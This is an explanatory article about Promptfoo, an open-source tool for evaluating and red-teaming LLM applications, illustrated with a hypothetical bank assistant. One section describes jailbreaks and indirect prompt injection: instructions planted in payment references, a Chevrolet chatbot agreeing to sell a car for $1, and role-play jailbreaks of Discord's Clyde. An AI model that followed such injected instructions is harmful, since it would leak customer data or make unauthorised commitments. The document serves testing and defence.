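# Promptfoo before the OpenAI acquisition: an open-source tool for evaluating and red-teaming language-model applications

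## What Promptfoo is and why applications built on language models need their own tests

Promptfoo is an open-source tool for testing software built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to generate replies to written prompts. Ian Webster, a software engineer, released it in 2023, and in 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it, also called Promptfoo. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo. The tool remains open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, and OpenAI (2026) promised to keep developing the public version.

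Developers run Promptfoo from the command line or call it as a library from their own code. It sends chosen inputs to a model or a whole application and scores the outputs. It also generates hostile inputs to test whether an attacker could make the application misbehave.

### The parts of an LLM application

Most companies that offer an AI assistant build it around a model someone else trained, adding their own instructions, documents, tools and code. The whole product is called an LLM application.

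A bank might build a customer-service assistant for its website using a model from an outside supplier. The bank's developers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that goes to the model before anything the customer types: be polite, discuss only the bank's products, give no investment advice. Because the bank's fee tables and terms are long and change often, the software looks up the relevant passages for each question and adds them to the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To answer questions about a particular customer's account, the assistant needs a tool, in this case a function that takes an account number and returns the balance and recent transactions. Ordinary code, including the login page and the program that assembles each prompt, connects these parts.

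Suppose a customer asks why the bank took $12 from her account last week. The code combines the system prompt, a few passages from the fee table and her question into one text and sends it to the model. The model can't access the bank's database directly, so it returns a tool call, a structured request for the code to look up her account. The code runs the lookup, adds the transactions to the text and calls the model again. This time the model answers that the $12 was a foreign-transaction fee. The assistant counts as an agent, though a simple one, because it takes several steps and acts through tools.

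### Why ordinary software tests fit badly

The bank's developers can test the account lookup by giving it a known account number and checking that it returns the right balance. The same input always produces the same output, only one output is correct, and editing the text of the welcome page doesn't change it. The model, however, can answer the same question differently each time, more than one answer can be correct, and an edit to the wording of its prompt can change its answers.

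Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming* guide describes language models as stochastic, meaning that the same input can produce a different output each time. A single passing test is therefore weak evidence that an application works. If an assistant misstates a fee in one run out of twenty on average, one test run will miss the fault 95% of the time, and twenty independent runs will all miss it about 36% of the time.

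Many different answers are also acceptable. In *Prompt Engineering vs. Blind Prompting*, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto (2023) describes a very simple task, extracting the date from a calendar entry such as "CorpConf on 11/4". Even there a model may reply with a full sentence, add a full stop or change the capitals, so Hashimoto removes such differences before comparing the reply with the expected one. That will not work for the bank, because an explanation of the $12 fee has hundreds of good wordings, and a wrong explanation can share nearly every word with a right one, for example if it calls the fee refundable when it isn't.

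Changing a prompt can also break something that used to work, which programmers call a regression. Webster (2023), in *An open-source framework for prompt engineering*, compared tuning a complex prompt to a game of whack-a-mole, in which a fix for one use breaks an unrelated one. At the bank, a developer might respond to complaints about long answers by adding an instruction to keep replies short, after which the assistant stops mentioning the deadline for disputing a charge. The developer edited nothing about disputes, and no error message appears. A new model can cause a regression too. Hashimoto warned that the same prompt may do worse on a more powerful model. He cited no studies and told doubters to test it themselves, which is reasonable because a team that switches models has to run that test anyway.

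The lookup function, the login and the rest of the conventional code still need ordinary tests. Webster also preferred simple programmatic checks of a model's output wherever they were sufficient, because they are cheap, quick and deterministic. But customers can type anything, and the bank cannot list every question in advance. Hashimoto pointed out that a prompt with a perfect score on its tests probably still fails on inputs that nobody has tried.

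### Tests in place of trial and error

In early 2023, developers often improved a prompt by editing it, trying a couple of questions and keeping the new version if the answers looked right. Hashimoto called this "blind prompting". Webster adopted the term in May 2023, in the post that introduced Promptfoo, and guessed from what he saw online that most developers worked this way. *Intro*, an early page of Promptfoo's documentation, gave the tool's goal as "test-driven prompt engineering, not trial-and-error". The phrase adapts test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code.

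The bank's team might start by writing test cases. Each one combines an input, such as the question about the $12, with assertions, Promptfoo's term for the checks that the answer must pass. One assertion might require the words "foreign transaction" to appear. Another might send the answer to an LLM judge, a language model that grades it against written criteria, such as whether it explains the charge without blaming the customer. The team would then draft a new prompt, run every test case on the old and new versions, and compare the scores.

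Webster's post gives the size of such a run as the number of models times the number of prompts times the number of inputs. Two models, three prompts and fifty questions produce 300 outputs, more than most people would want to read after each edit. Promptfoo calls whatever takes the prompt and returns the output a provider, which can be a model's programming interface, a web endpoint or a script. The bank can therefore run the same questions against the model alone or against the finished assistant.

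Webster suggested that companies keep adding test cases by asking users to mark especially good or bad answers and turning those answers into tests. He also wanted prompt tests to become part of the development process, as unit tests are. In practice, this means using continuous integration (CI), which runs automated tests each time someone changes the code. Discord, the chat platform where Webster had worked, took a similar approach with its chatbot Clyde. By Promptfoo's account, Discord used an early version of the tool and required an evaluation for every change to a prompt or workflow.

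Promptfoo's early documentation calls testing prompts "much more effective" than trial and error. It illustrates the method with three prompts about the effects of technologies on industries, one of which met 80% of the stated requirements while the others met 40%. The example shows that tests can rank prompts, but it doesn't compare a team that writes tests with a team that judges by eye, so the claim rests mostly on the analogy with the rest of software engineering. Webster was modest about the process and called it normal for anyone iterating on a complex system. Tests can also mislead. Google's *Evaluation-driven development*, a course page that teaches a similar cycle, warns developers against patching a prompt with narrow rules, such as a ban on one overused phrase, when the fault is more general. A team that does this can raise its score without improving the assistant much.

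Still, the approach drew early interest from the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2023), which in September 2023 listed Promptfoo as a tool worth assessing and described its purpose in the same test-driven terms.

### Evaluation and red teaming

The tests so far check whether the assistant does its job for customers who want it to. This is called evaluation. An evaluation, or eval, runs chosen inputs through a model or application and scores the outputs against stated criteria. Red teaming checks whether someone can make the assistant misbehave. The tester sends hostile inputs to find the failures before others do. OpenAI's *Red teaming* page for developers makes the same distinction and says that mature testing programmes often use both.

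At the bank, an evaluation might include a question about the fee for withdrawing cash abroad and check that the assistant gives the current figure. In a red-team test, a supposed customer might try to get a neighbour's balance or a written promise of a refund that the bank never offered. The assistant is called the target, and each hostile input is a probe. Promptfoo produces probes with modules called plugins, one for each kind of risk. It also has strategies, which alter the probes or change how they reach the target.

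Evaluations and red-team tests both send an input and check the output, but their results mean different things. Evaluation questions represent what ordinary customers ask, so the pass rate roughly estimates how often the assistant serves people well. A bank might accept 98% for questions about branch opening hours. An attacker, however, chooses the inputs, can try again after each failure and needs only one that works. This is why the programmer Simon Willison argues in *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of posts on attacks against LLM applications, that 99% is a failing grade in application security.

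Promptfoo began with evaluation. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write that they soon saw adversarial testing as the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large companies. Those companies were also their customers, so the founders had a commercial reason to stress it. The consultancy Thoughtworks reported in November 2026 that it had used Promptfoo to red-team a working conversational assistant, replacing improvised manual probing with tests the team could rerun after every fix.

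### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two kinds of attack are common in red teaming. The first, a jailbreak, is an input meant to make a model produce what its rules forbid. It targets the safety training done by the model's maker, and the attacker is usually the user. For instance, users of Discord's Clyde chatbot got forbidden content by framing their requests as role play.

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in text that an application takes in as data. Willison, who coined the term in 2022, defines it by the combining of trusted and untrusted text. The bank's assistant combines them whenever it answers a question about an account. Anyone who sends a customer money can write a short payment reference, and the lookup tool returns that reference along with the amount. If a fraudster puts an instruction there, the model receives it in the same stream of text as the bank's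 own instructions, and the customer may never see it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the text in something the application will read later.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the security flaws in LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, but there is no dependable remedy for prompt injection. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, called it an unsolved problem in October 2025. Willison (2026) describes later research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models still cannot reliably distinguish privileged text, such as a system prompt, from text supplied by an untrusted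 user.

Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking* notes that OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes a widely used list of security risks, counts jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Willison acknowledges that the two overlap a good deal, since many chat products put some of their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them. He keeps the terms separate because a jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot, whereas an injection can trigger any action the application is able to take. The two attacks also need different defences. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may let through a polite request to forward some sales figures, because the request looks harmless unless one knows who wrote it.

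### Why testing the model is not enough

Model makers run their own red teams. In Promptfoo's 2024 funding announcement, Webster argued that those teams do not always look for the failures that matter to application developers, such as assistants that promise free cars, customer-service agents that reveal database information, and homework tutors that offer political opinions.

In each of these examples, the model could pass a sensible safety test on its own. A sentence agreeing to give away a car is harmless in a short story but a problem in a dealer's chat window, where a customer can read it as an offer. Something close to this happened when Chris Bakke, a company founder, got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a 2024 Tahoe for $1. Promptfoo's guide lists the case under jailbreaking. By Willison's definition it looks more like prompt injection, because Bakke replaced the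 dealer's objective with a new one and didn't need to defeat any safety training. A political opinion may be fine in a general chatbot but unacceptable from a tutor for children, and a model has no database to reveal unless an application gives it access to one.

Promptfoo's guide lists leaks of personal data as both a model risk and an application risk, with different sources for each. A model can repeat personal details from its training data, and its maker can test for that. The bank's customer records were presumably not in the training data. They reach the model only when the lookup tool fetches them, so no test by the model's maker could have caught the assistant reading one customer's transactions to another.

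Webster was using this argument to sell a product, but NIST, which has no product to sell, reaches much the same conclusion. It traces many of the attacks in its taxonomy to common features of LLM applications, and the bank's assistant has most of these features. An attacker can override or extract the system prompt. Outside text enters through the payment references. The website displays the model's output, the code acts on the model's tool calls, and the result of each call goes back into the prompt, where it can influence the next step.

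The surrounding code can also make an application safer than its model. Willison advises developers to assume that an injection will succeed and to limit the damage it could do. For example, the bank could write its lookup function to return only the logged-in customer's account, whatever account number the model puts in the tool call. A test of the model alone would record a dangerous request for another customer's account, while a test of the whole assistant would show that no data came out.

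For this reason, Promptfoo's guide recommends testing end to end in a realistic setting, with the tools and safeguards connected. It also favours black-box testing, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Access to a model's weights allows stronger attacks, but most developers rent their models and don't have that access, nor would an outside attacker on the bank's website.

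## How an evaluation runs, from the configuration file to the results table

To run an evaluation, a developer installs Promptfoo, writes a configuration file, enters `promptfoo eval` and reads the results in the terminal or a browser. Promptfoo runs on Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2025, the commands for getting started were `npx promptfoo@latest init`, which creates a starter configuration, and `npx promptfoo eval`, which runs it. Most model suppliers require an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill. The developer saves the key as an environment variable, a named setting that Promptfoo reads when it starts.

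### The configuration file

The `eval` command looks for `promptfooconfig.yaml` in the current folder. YAML is a plain-text format that uses indentation to show which settings belong together. Promptfoo's *Reference* lists three required parts of this file: the prompts, the providers that answer them, and the test cases.

Suppose the bank wants to compare its current prompt with a draft that asks for shorter answers, using three models and twenty customer questions. The file could look like this, with model names from mid-2025:

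```yaml
prompts:
  - 'You are a bank assistant. Records: {{records}} Question: {{question}}'
  - 'You are a bank assistant. Reply in two sentences at most. Records: {{records}} Question: {{question}}'

providers:
  - openai:gpt-4.1-mini
  - openai:gpt-4.1
  - anthropic:messages:claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219

tests:
  - vars:
      records: 'Hotel in Lisbon, $400. Foreign transaction fee, $12.'
      question: 'Why did you take $12 from my account last week?'
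    assert:
      - type: icontains
        value: foreign
  - file://fee_questions.csv
```

The names in double braces are variables. Each test case supplies their values under `vars` and its checks under `assert`. The `icontains` check passes if the answer includes the word "foreign" in upper or lower case. The last line loads nineteen more cases from a spreadsheet file.

Promptfoo runs every case with every prompt on every provider, so an evaluation with 2 prompts, 3 models as providers and 20 cases produces 120 outputs. The results table has a row for each of the 20 cases and a column for each of the 6 prompt-model pairs. Adding a fourth model would produce 40 more outputs, compared with 6 for an extra case.

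The number of calls can be higher than the number of outputs. If ten of the bank's cases each use an LLM judge once, 60 outputs need a second call for grading, which brings the total to 180. Setting the `repeat` option to 5 would raise that to 900. Promptfoo's *Getting started* gives a similar count of 45 calls, plus those for grading, for an example with 15 riddles and three models.

A variable can also hold a list, in which case Promptfoo tests every combination of values. One entry with four account types and five questions would produce all twenty of the bank's cases. This saves typing, but every combination gets the same checks, even where they don't suit it. An early Promptfoo configuration guide combines three languages with three greetings and checks all nine translations for similarity in meaning to "Hello world", so a correct French translation of "How are you?" would probably fail.

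Checks that apply everywhere can go under `defaultTest`, which adds them to every case. The bank might use it to require that no answer blames the customer.

The example above tests bare models, so the file has to supply the instructions and account records. If the provider is the finished assistant, the prompt can be just `{{question}}`, because the assistant's code adds the rest. The model is then also set inside the assistant, so to compare two versions of the assistant, the bank would run them at separate web addresses and list both as providers.

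### What happens in each cell

For each cell of the grid, Promptfoo first fills in the template, replacing `{{question}}` with the customer's words and `{{records}}` with the transactions. Templates can also contain conditions and loops, and a script can supply a variable's value. The bank could use a script to run its real document search and put the passages it finds into the prompt.

Promptfoo then calls the provider, unless its cache of earlier replies already has one for the same request. In that case, it uses the cached reply (Promptfoo, *Caching*).

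The developer can then use a transform, a short piece of code that changes the output before scoring. If the bank's assistant returns each answer with a session number, a transform can extract the answer. Promptfoo applies the provider's transform first and then the test case's own, or the one in `defaultTest` if the case has none. An individual assertion can add another transform. A transform that picks the wrong field will make a good answer fail, so a column full of failures may mean the test setup is wrong.

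Promptfoo runs the case's assertions on the resulting text, and each one returns a pass or fail and a score. Promptfoo then saves a record of the cell with the model, the prompt, the variables, the reply, the time taken, the score and the reason for the grade. Willison (2025), in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino’s SNAP evals*, found these records in a SQLite database, a single file on the user's computer, and opened it with his own database tools.

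### Parallel calls and rate limits

Promptfoo makes up to four calls at once by default. If each reply takes five seconds, the bank's 120 calls take two and a half minutes instead of ten. Willison's run produced 175 results, and his progress bars counted up to 43 or 44, which is consistent with four queues splitting the work evenly.

Suppliers limit how many requests an account can send in a given time and answer any excess with an error, usually code 429. Promptfoo then waits and tries again, waiting longer after each refusal. A developer can also reduce the number of parallel calls or set a fixed delay between calls. By July 2026, according to Promptfoo's *Rate Limits*, the tool also reduced parallel calls automatically and retried up to three times by default, starting with a wait of about a second.

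### Caching

Caching saves time and money when a developer changes only part of a test. If the bank edits one of its two prompts, 60 of the 120 requests stay the same, and Promptfoo can answer those from the cache. This is useful with the `--watch` option, which starts a new run each time the configuration changes.

Promptfoo decides whether two requests are the same by comparing keys built from the provider's identifier, the content of the prompt, the provider's settings and, where they apply, the test variables. The settings include temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Changing any part of the key leads to a new call. Stored replies expire after 14 days by default, and Promptfoo also clears entries if the cache grows beyond 10 megabytes or 10,000 files.

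The documentation is inconsistent about whether caching is on by default. The caching page and the configuration reference list it as on, while a table in Promptfoo's *Command line* lists it as off. A developer can add `--no-cache` to the command to make sure caching is off.

Promptfoo doesn't cache errors or empty replies. If it did, a one-minute outage at a provider could make the same test fail for two weeks. Willison's run had 50 errors because he saved his Google key under the wrong name. If he had corrected the name and rerun the tests with the cache on, Promptfoo would have repeated those 50 calls and could have taken the other 125 replies from the cache.

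The cache can also hide variation between runs. If an assistant misstates a fee in one answer out of twenty, the mistake will probably appear in twenty independent runs. With the cache on, twenty runs produce one new answer and nineteen copies of it, so the chance of seeing the mistake is only 5%, and twenty passes look like evidence that the assistant is reliable. The `--repeat` option asks each question several times in one run, but Promptfoo doesn't list the repetition number as part of the cache key, so the repeats may also be copies. Using `--repeat` and `--no-cache` together is the safe way to measure variation.

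The cache can also hide changes in a finished application. For a web endpoint, the cache key consists of the address and the details of the request. If the bank rewrites the system prompt on its server or updates the fee table, the key stays the same, so Promptfoo can return the old version's answer for up to 14 days and miss a regression. The same thing can happen when a supplier updates a model without changing its name. The bank should therefore turn the cache off when it tests the whole assistant, even though the runs will cost more.

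### Reading the results

When the run ends, Promptfoo prints the grid in the terminal, with the output and a pass or fail in each cell, followed by the totals. Willison ran tests that Dave Guarino had written to check how well models answer questions about SNAP, the US food-stamp programme, and after a few minutes he had 78 successes, 47 failures and 50 errors.

A failure means that the provider's answer did not pass, while an error means that something went wrong before there was an answer to grade. Promptfoo reported a pass rate of 44.57% (78 out of 175), which counted the 50 errors caused by a misnamed key against the models. Among the 125 answers that came back, the pass rate was 62.4%.

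The summary also counts tokens, the units of text that suppliers bill for. Willison's run used 59,080 tokens for the answers and 8,981 for the grading. He calculated that the answers would have cost $3.28 if every token had gone to the most expensive model in the test, and the actual cost was lower.

The command `promptfoo view` opens the same grid in a browser, using a small web server on the developer's machine. There the developer can look through the latest and earlier runs and show the full prompt in each cell, which helps catch an empty variable. Assertions are optional, and according to Promptfoo, many people find it useful just to read the outputs side by side. Promptfoo can also save the results as a web page, a spreadsheet file, or JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read.

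Based on a quick trial, Willison called Promptfoo possibly the most mature open-source tool of its kind at the time, though he had been looking for a good evaluation tool for a while.

### Where test cases come from

Developers can write test cases by hand in the configuration file, starting with the most common questions and the failures they most want to avoid. For larger sets, a table is often easier, and Promptfoo can read one from a CSV file or directly from a Google Sheet. Each column heading becomes a variable, and a column called `__expected` holds the check. This lets the bank's fee specialists write tests without learning YAML.

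Guarino kept his SNAP questions in a Google Sheet. One is whether someone in Kentucky with a drug felony conviction can be eligible. The model is instructed to answer only YES, NO or REFUSE, and the check looks for YES. Another is what a person can do after a letter denying them benefits for high income. An LLM judge checks whether the answer mentions an appeal or a fair hearing. Both checks depend on someone who knows the programme's rules.

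A script can also build test cases from a company's own database, and Promptfoo can import public datasets from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. Each row of an imported dataset becomes a test case.

The command `promptfoo generate dataset` uses a language model to write new cases. The model receives the prompts and any existing cases, then creates personas, or imaginary users, and writes inputs for each. For the bank, the personas might include a student abroad, a retired couple and the owner of a small shop. Promptfoo labels the command a beta feature, and by default it generates five personas with three cases each. Those fifteen cases would add 90 outputs to the bank's grid.

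Developers can steer the generator with instructions, such as a request for edge cases in international travel. They can save the generated cases to a separate file, then review them and delete poor ones before use. Another command, `promptfoo generate assertions`, proposes five checks by default. It writes Python code to test objective requirements and writes criteria for a grading model to assess subjective ones.

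Generated cases are useful before launch, when the bank has no customer questions to draw on. They can also suggest situations the developers forgot. But Promptfoo advises that a dataset should match an application's true inputs as closely as possible, and the generator works only from the prompts and existing cases. These don't show that customers call the foreign-transaction fee "the Lisbon thing", or that many of them paste in half a bank statement and ask what it means.

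Generated cases can miss a large share of real questions. If one real question in ten is about disputing a charge, but neither the prompt nor the existing cases mention disputes, the generator may write no cases about them. An assistant that got every dispute question wrong and everything else right would then score 100% in the evaluation but answer 10% of real questions incorrectly. A sample of real questions, with personal details removed, would probably reveal the problem, but more generated cases of the same kind would not.

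Generated checks carry a similar risk, because a model that writes both the question and the standard for a good answer can make the same error in both. Someone who knows the bank's fees has to review the checks.

### Use from code and in continuous integration

Developers can also call Promptfoo from a JavaScript program. The program passes the test suite and the run options to a function called `evaluate` and receives the results, as shown in July 2025 guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department. The suite has the same parts as the YAML file. Promptfoo's *Using the node package* explains that a prompt, a provider or a check can also be an ordinary JavaScript function. The bank's developers could therefore call the assistant's code directly, without setting up a web endpoint.

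A team that prefers the command line can still attach code to a Promptfoo run through hooks, which are functions that run before or after the whole suite or each test. The bank could use one to restore a test account to its original balance before every question, so that one case doesn't affect the next.

Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, as the page stood in November 2026, gives an example of continuous integration on GitHub, the code-hosting site. When a developer proposes a change to the configuration or to a file in the prompts folder, GitHub starts a fresh machine, installs Node.js, runs the evaluation and saves the report. If any test fails, the check fails. The team can set GitHub to refuse the change until the check passes.

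The example runs an evaluation only when the prompts or the configuration change. A change to the bank's document search could therefore put the wrong fee table into every answer without triggering an evaluation. The bank would need to add the search code to the list of watched files. The example also reuses the cache from earlier runs, which could return old answers if the provider is the finished assistant.

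Promptfoo signals a failure to the CI system through its exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. The `eval` command exits with code 100 if the pass rate is below a set minimum. The default minimum is 100%, so one failed test fails the run, which is too strict for many model tests. If each of the bank's 120 outputs has a 99% chance of passing, and the outcomes are independent, the whole run has only about a 30% chance of passing, even when the change being tested is harmless.

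The bank could lower the minimum to 95%, which allows six failures out of 120 and would nearly always let harmless changes through. But the grid also has six columns, so one question could fail with every prompt and every model and the run would still pass. If that question were about the deadline for disputing a charge, the bank would probably want to block the change. It could catch such a failure by running the few essential cases separately, with a minimum of 100% and no cache.

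Promptfoo also suggests a script that calculates the pass rate and stops the process if the rate is below 95%. The script divides successes by successes plus failures. It leaves out errors, which were counted in the figure Willison saw in his terminal, so with his numbers it would give 62.4%. If most calls ended in errors and the few remaining answers were good, the script would report a high pass rate, so a team that uses it should also check the number of errors. The team would also have to lower Promptfoo's own minimum pass rate, because many CI systems stop at the first command that returns a failure and would never reach the script.

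### Spending and live traffic

Promptfoo can check the cost and speed of each answer, but only after the answer arrives, so these checks do not cap spending or stop slow requests. Separate settings limit how long a single call or a whole evaluation may take. A developer can limit the bill by trying a random sample of the cases first or by setting a spending limit with the supplier, if the supplier offers one.

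An evaluation also covers only the inputs in its test suite, and runs only when a person or a scheduled job starts it. It does not monitor live traffic, so if the bank's assistant gives a customer the wrong fee, the evaluation will not record the error or warn the staff. Promptfoo reports that Discord, alongside its evaluations of its chatbot Clyde, ran moderation and monitoring software to spot trends in hostile messages and set up ways to report problems. The bank would need something similar to find the wrong answer. Its developers could then add the customer's question to `fee_questions.csv`.

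## How outputs are scored

Promptfoo scores each output with assertions, and most scores run from 0 to 1. Each assertion specifies a type of check and usually a value to check against. A test case can have any number of assertions. Adding `not-` to the start of a type reverses the check, so the bank could use `not-icontains` to fail any answer that includes the words "guaranteed refund".

Some assertions run ordinary code, some measure how closely the output resembles a reference answer, and others ask a language model to grade it.

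### Checks in ordinary code

The simplest checks compare text. `equals` requires an exact match, which suits Guarino's YES-or-NO questions about food stamps but not an explanation of a fee. `contains` looks for given text anywhere in the output, and `regex` looks for a pattern, such as a dollar sign followed by digits. These checks can easily pass wrong answers. A check for "$12" passes an answer that gives the fee as $120, and a check for "foreign" passes "This was not a foreign transaction fee."

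If other software has to read the assistant's replies, `is-json` can check that the whole reply is valid JSON. It can also compare the reply with a schema, which describes the fields the reply must have. The bank's schema might require a field called `fee` that holds a number of at least zero, but a wrong fee would still pass if it met that requirement.

The `is-refusal` check looks for common phrases such as "I cannot assist with that". It also counts an empty reply as a refusal, so an assistant that returned nothing because of a bug would pass a test that required it to refuse.

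Two checks don't depend on the answer's text. `cost` fails an answer that costs more than a set amount, though in July 2025 it worked only with OpenAI's GPT models and custom providers. `latency` fails an answer that takes longer than a set number of milliseconds. The developer has to turn off the cache for this check, because a saved reply takes almost no time to load.

For anything else, a developer can write a check in JavaScript or Python. The function receives the output and the test case's variables, so the bank could extract every dollar amount from an answer and check that it appears in the customer's records. That would catch an assistant that gave the $12 fee as $72, however it worded the answer. The function can return true or false, a number to use as the score, or a full result with a reason. Other assertion types check an agent's tool calls and the record of its steps.

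### Similarity to a reference answer

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other. A program can build it up from shorter pieces:

```
d(i, 0) = i        d(0, j) = j

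d(i, j) = the smallest of:   d(i-1, j) + 1
                             d(i, j-1) + 1
                             d(i-1, j-1) + c
```

Here c is 0 if character i of the first text matches character j of the second, and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the bank's reference answer is "The fee is $12". A `levenshtein` check with a limit of 3 would pass "The fee is $72", which has the wrong amount but is only one edit away, and fail "The charge is $12", which is correct but five edits away.

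Other checks count shared words and phrases. ROUGE-N measures how much of the reference appears in the output, and BLEU measures how much of the output appears in the reference. GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences, counts every run of one to four words in each text, calculates the share of each text's runs that also appear in the other, and uses the lower share as the score. If the reference is "the foreign transaction fee is not refundable" and the output drops the "not", the reference has 22 runs and the output has 18, with 15 in common. The shares are 15/22 (0.68) and 15/18 (0.83), so the score is 0.68, which is above Promptfoo's default threshold of 0.5 even though the output means the opposite of the reference.

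Promptfoo's `similar` check compares embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists even when they share few words. By default, Promptfoo uses an OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large, to compute an embedding of the output and another of the reference. It then calculates their cosine similarity:

```
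similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. The check passes if the similarity reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 in Promptfoo's example. If a developer lists several reference answers, the output has to be close to at least one of them.

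Many practitioners object that generic similarity scores are of little use in most LLM applications, and they are right about the bank's fee questions. An answer's correctness often depends on one number or one "not", which barely changes the score, while a good answer in different words can score badly. Developers also can't tell what to fix from a score of 0.78.

The objection is weaker when there is one standard answer and a wrong answer would probably be about something else. For example, the bank might want every question about a forgotten password to produce the same reset instructions. The June 2026 version of Promptfoo's guide *LLM as a Judge* recommends embedding similarity for this kind of test because it is usually cheaper and more stable than a judge. The guide advises developers to tune the threshold on labelled paraphrases first. Edit distance can be useful for short strings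 such as a surname copied from a form, where a difference of one letter is probably a typing error.

### How the scores combine

The score of a test case is the weighted average of its assertion scores. Each assertion has a weight of 1 unless the developer changes it. The bank might check one answer in three ways and give the first check double weight:

```yaml
assert:
  - type: icontains
    value: foreign
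    weight: 2
  - type: llm-rubric
    value: 'Explains what the fee is for and why it applied'
  - type: javascript
    value: output.length < 600
```

Suppose the answer includes the word "foreign" and is short enough, but a judge gives the explanation only half marks. The scores are 1, 0.5 and 1, with weights of 2, 1 and 1:

```
(2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 3.5 / 4 = 0.875
```

A separate rule determines whether the case passes, and Promptfoo's *Assertions & metrics* states it most clearly in its November 2026 version. If the test case has no threshold, every assertion with a weight above zero must pass. The case above therefore fails if the judge marked the explanation as a fail, despite its score of 0.875. If the test case has a threshold, only the combined score counts. With a threshold of 0.8, the case above passes even if the judge failed the explanation, and with a threshold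 of 0.9, it fails even if all three checks passed.

A threshold is therefore risky when one of the checks is essential. If the bank had five equally weighted checks and a threshold of 0.75, an answer that revealed another customer's balance could fail the privacy check but still pass overall with 0.8 by passing the other four. The bank could avoid this by leaving out the threshold, or by writing its own scoring function that fails the case whenever the privacy check fails.

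An assertion with a weight of 0 always passes and doesn't affect the score, so developers can use it to collect figures across a whole run. Each assertion can have a metric name, and Promptfoo adds up the results under each name. Developers can then define derived metrics, which are formulas that use those totals.

The F-score is one example. Promptfoo's July 2025 table of assertion types included it, but, as Promptfoo's later documentation points out, a developer has to build it from named metrics. Suppose the bank's assistant also has to label messages that dispute a charge, and 10 of 100 test messages are disputes. The assistant labels 12 messages as disputes. Eight of those labels are right (true positives), four are wrong (false positives), and it misses two real disputes (false negatives). Three JavaScript assertions, each with a weight of 0, count these outcomes, and the derived metrics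 do the rest:

```
precision = 8 / (8 + 4) = 0.67
recall    = 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.80
F-score   = 2 × 8 / (2 × 8 + 4 + 2) = 16 / 22 = 0.73
```

The assistant labelled 94 of the 100 messages correctly. An assistant that never labelled a message as a dispute would still get 90 right, but its F-score would be 0.

### The `llm-rubric` judge

`llm-rubric` is Promptfoo's general-purpose LLM judge. The developer writes a criterion in plain language, such as "explains the charge without blaming the customer", and Promptfoo inserts it into a grading prompt along with the output. By default, it doesn't insert anything else, such as the customer's question or the account records, so the judge can assess the tone of an answer about the $12 fee but not whether the amount is right. The bank can include both by putting `{{question}}` and `{{records}}` in the criterion, because Promptfoo fills in test variables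 there too.

The judge must return a JSON object with three fields: `reason`, a short explanation; `score`, a number from 0 to 1; and `pass`, which is true or false. The reason appears with the results, so a developer who disagrees with a verdict can see the explanation for it.

Promptfoo uses a default judge if the developer doesn't name one. Its July 2025 documentation gives the default as GPT-4o in one place and GPT-4.1 in others. By December 2026, according to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, the default depended on which API keys the developer had: GPT-5 for an OpenAI key, Claude Sonnet 5 for an Anthropic key and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Google key. Two colleagues with different keys could therefore run the same file and get different verdicts, and upgrading Promptfoo could change the judge even if the tests stayed the same. Developers can avoid both problems by naming a judge for the whole run,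 one test case or a single assertion. The most specific setting in the file takes priority.

The `pass` and `score` values that the judge returns can disagree. If the assertion has no threshold, only `pass` counts, so an output with `pass: true` and a score of 0 passes. If the threshold is 0.8, the output passes only if the judge returns `pass: true` and a score of at least 0.8. Leaving out the threshold can cause problems when a developer asks for a score with partial credit. Under the December 2026 rules, if the judge leaves out `pass`, any score above zero passes, so an answer that scores 0.1 passes.

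Several related checks give the judge different instructions. `model-graded-closedqa` has it answer yes or no. `g-eval` has it reason through the criteria before scoring and, by default, passes outputs that score at least 0.7. `select-best` shows the judge several outputs for the same test case and has it choose one. The chosen output passes and the others fail.

### Checks against facts and retrieved documents

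The `factuality` check has the judge compare the output with a reference answer and choose one of five categories: the output is a consistent subset of the reference, is a consistent superset of it, contains the same details, disagrees with it, or differs in ways that don't affect the facts. By default, the check fails only if the output disagrees with the reference.

This default lets answers pass despite omissions. If the bank's reference identifies the $12 as a foreign-transaction fee and gives the deadline for disputing it, an answer that leaves out the deadline still passes as a consistent subset. The check would then miss the regression that the prompt for shorter replies caused. The bank can prevent this by setting the score for subsets to 0. Supersets need care too, because what they add can't be checked against the reference.

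In applications that use retrieval-augmented generation, the search can fetch the wrong passages, or the model can misuse the right ones. Promptfoo has four checks that help distinguish these faults.

| Check | What it compares | A failure at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| `context-relevance` | The question with the retrieved passages | A question about foreign fees retrieves the mortgage terms |
| `context-recall` | An expected fact with the retrieved passages | The passages don't contain the current fee |
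| `context-faithfulness` | The answer with the retrieved passages | The answer promises a refund that no passage mentions |
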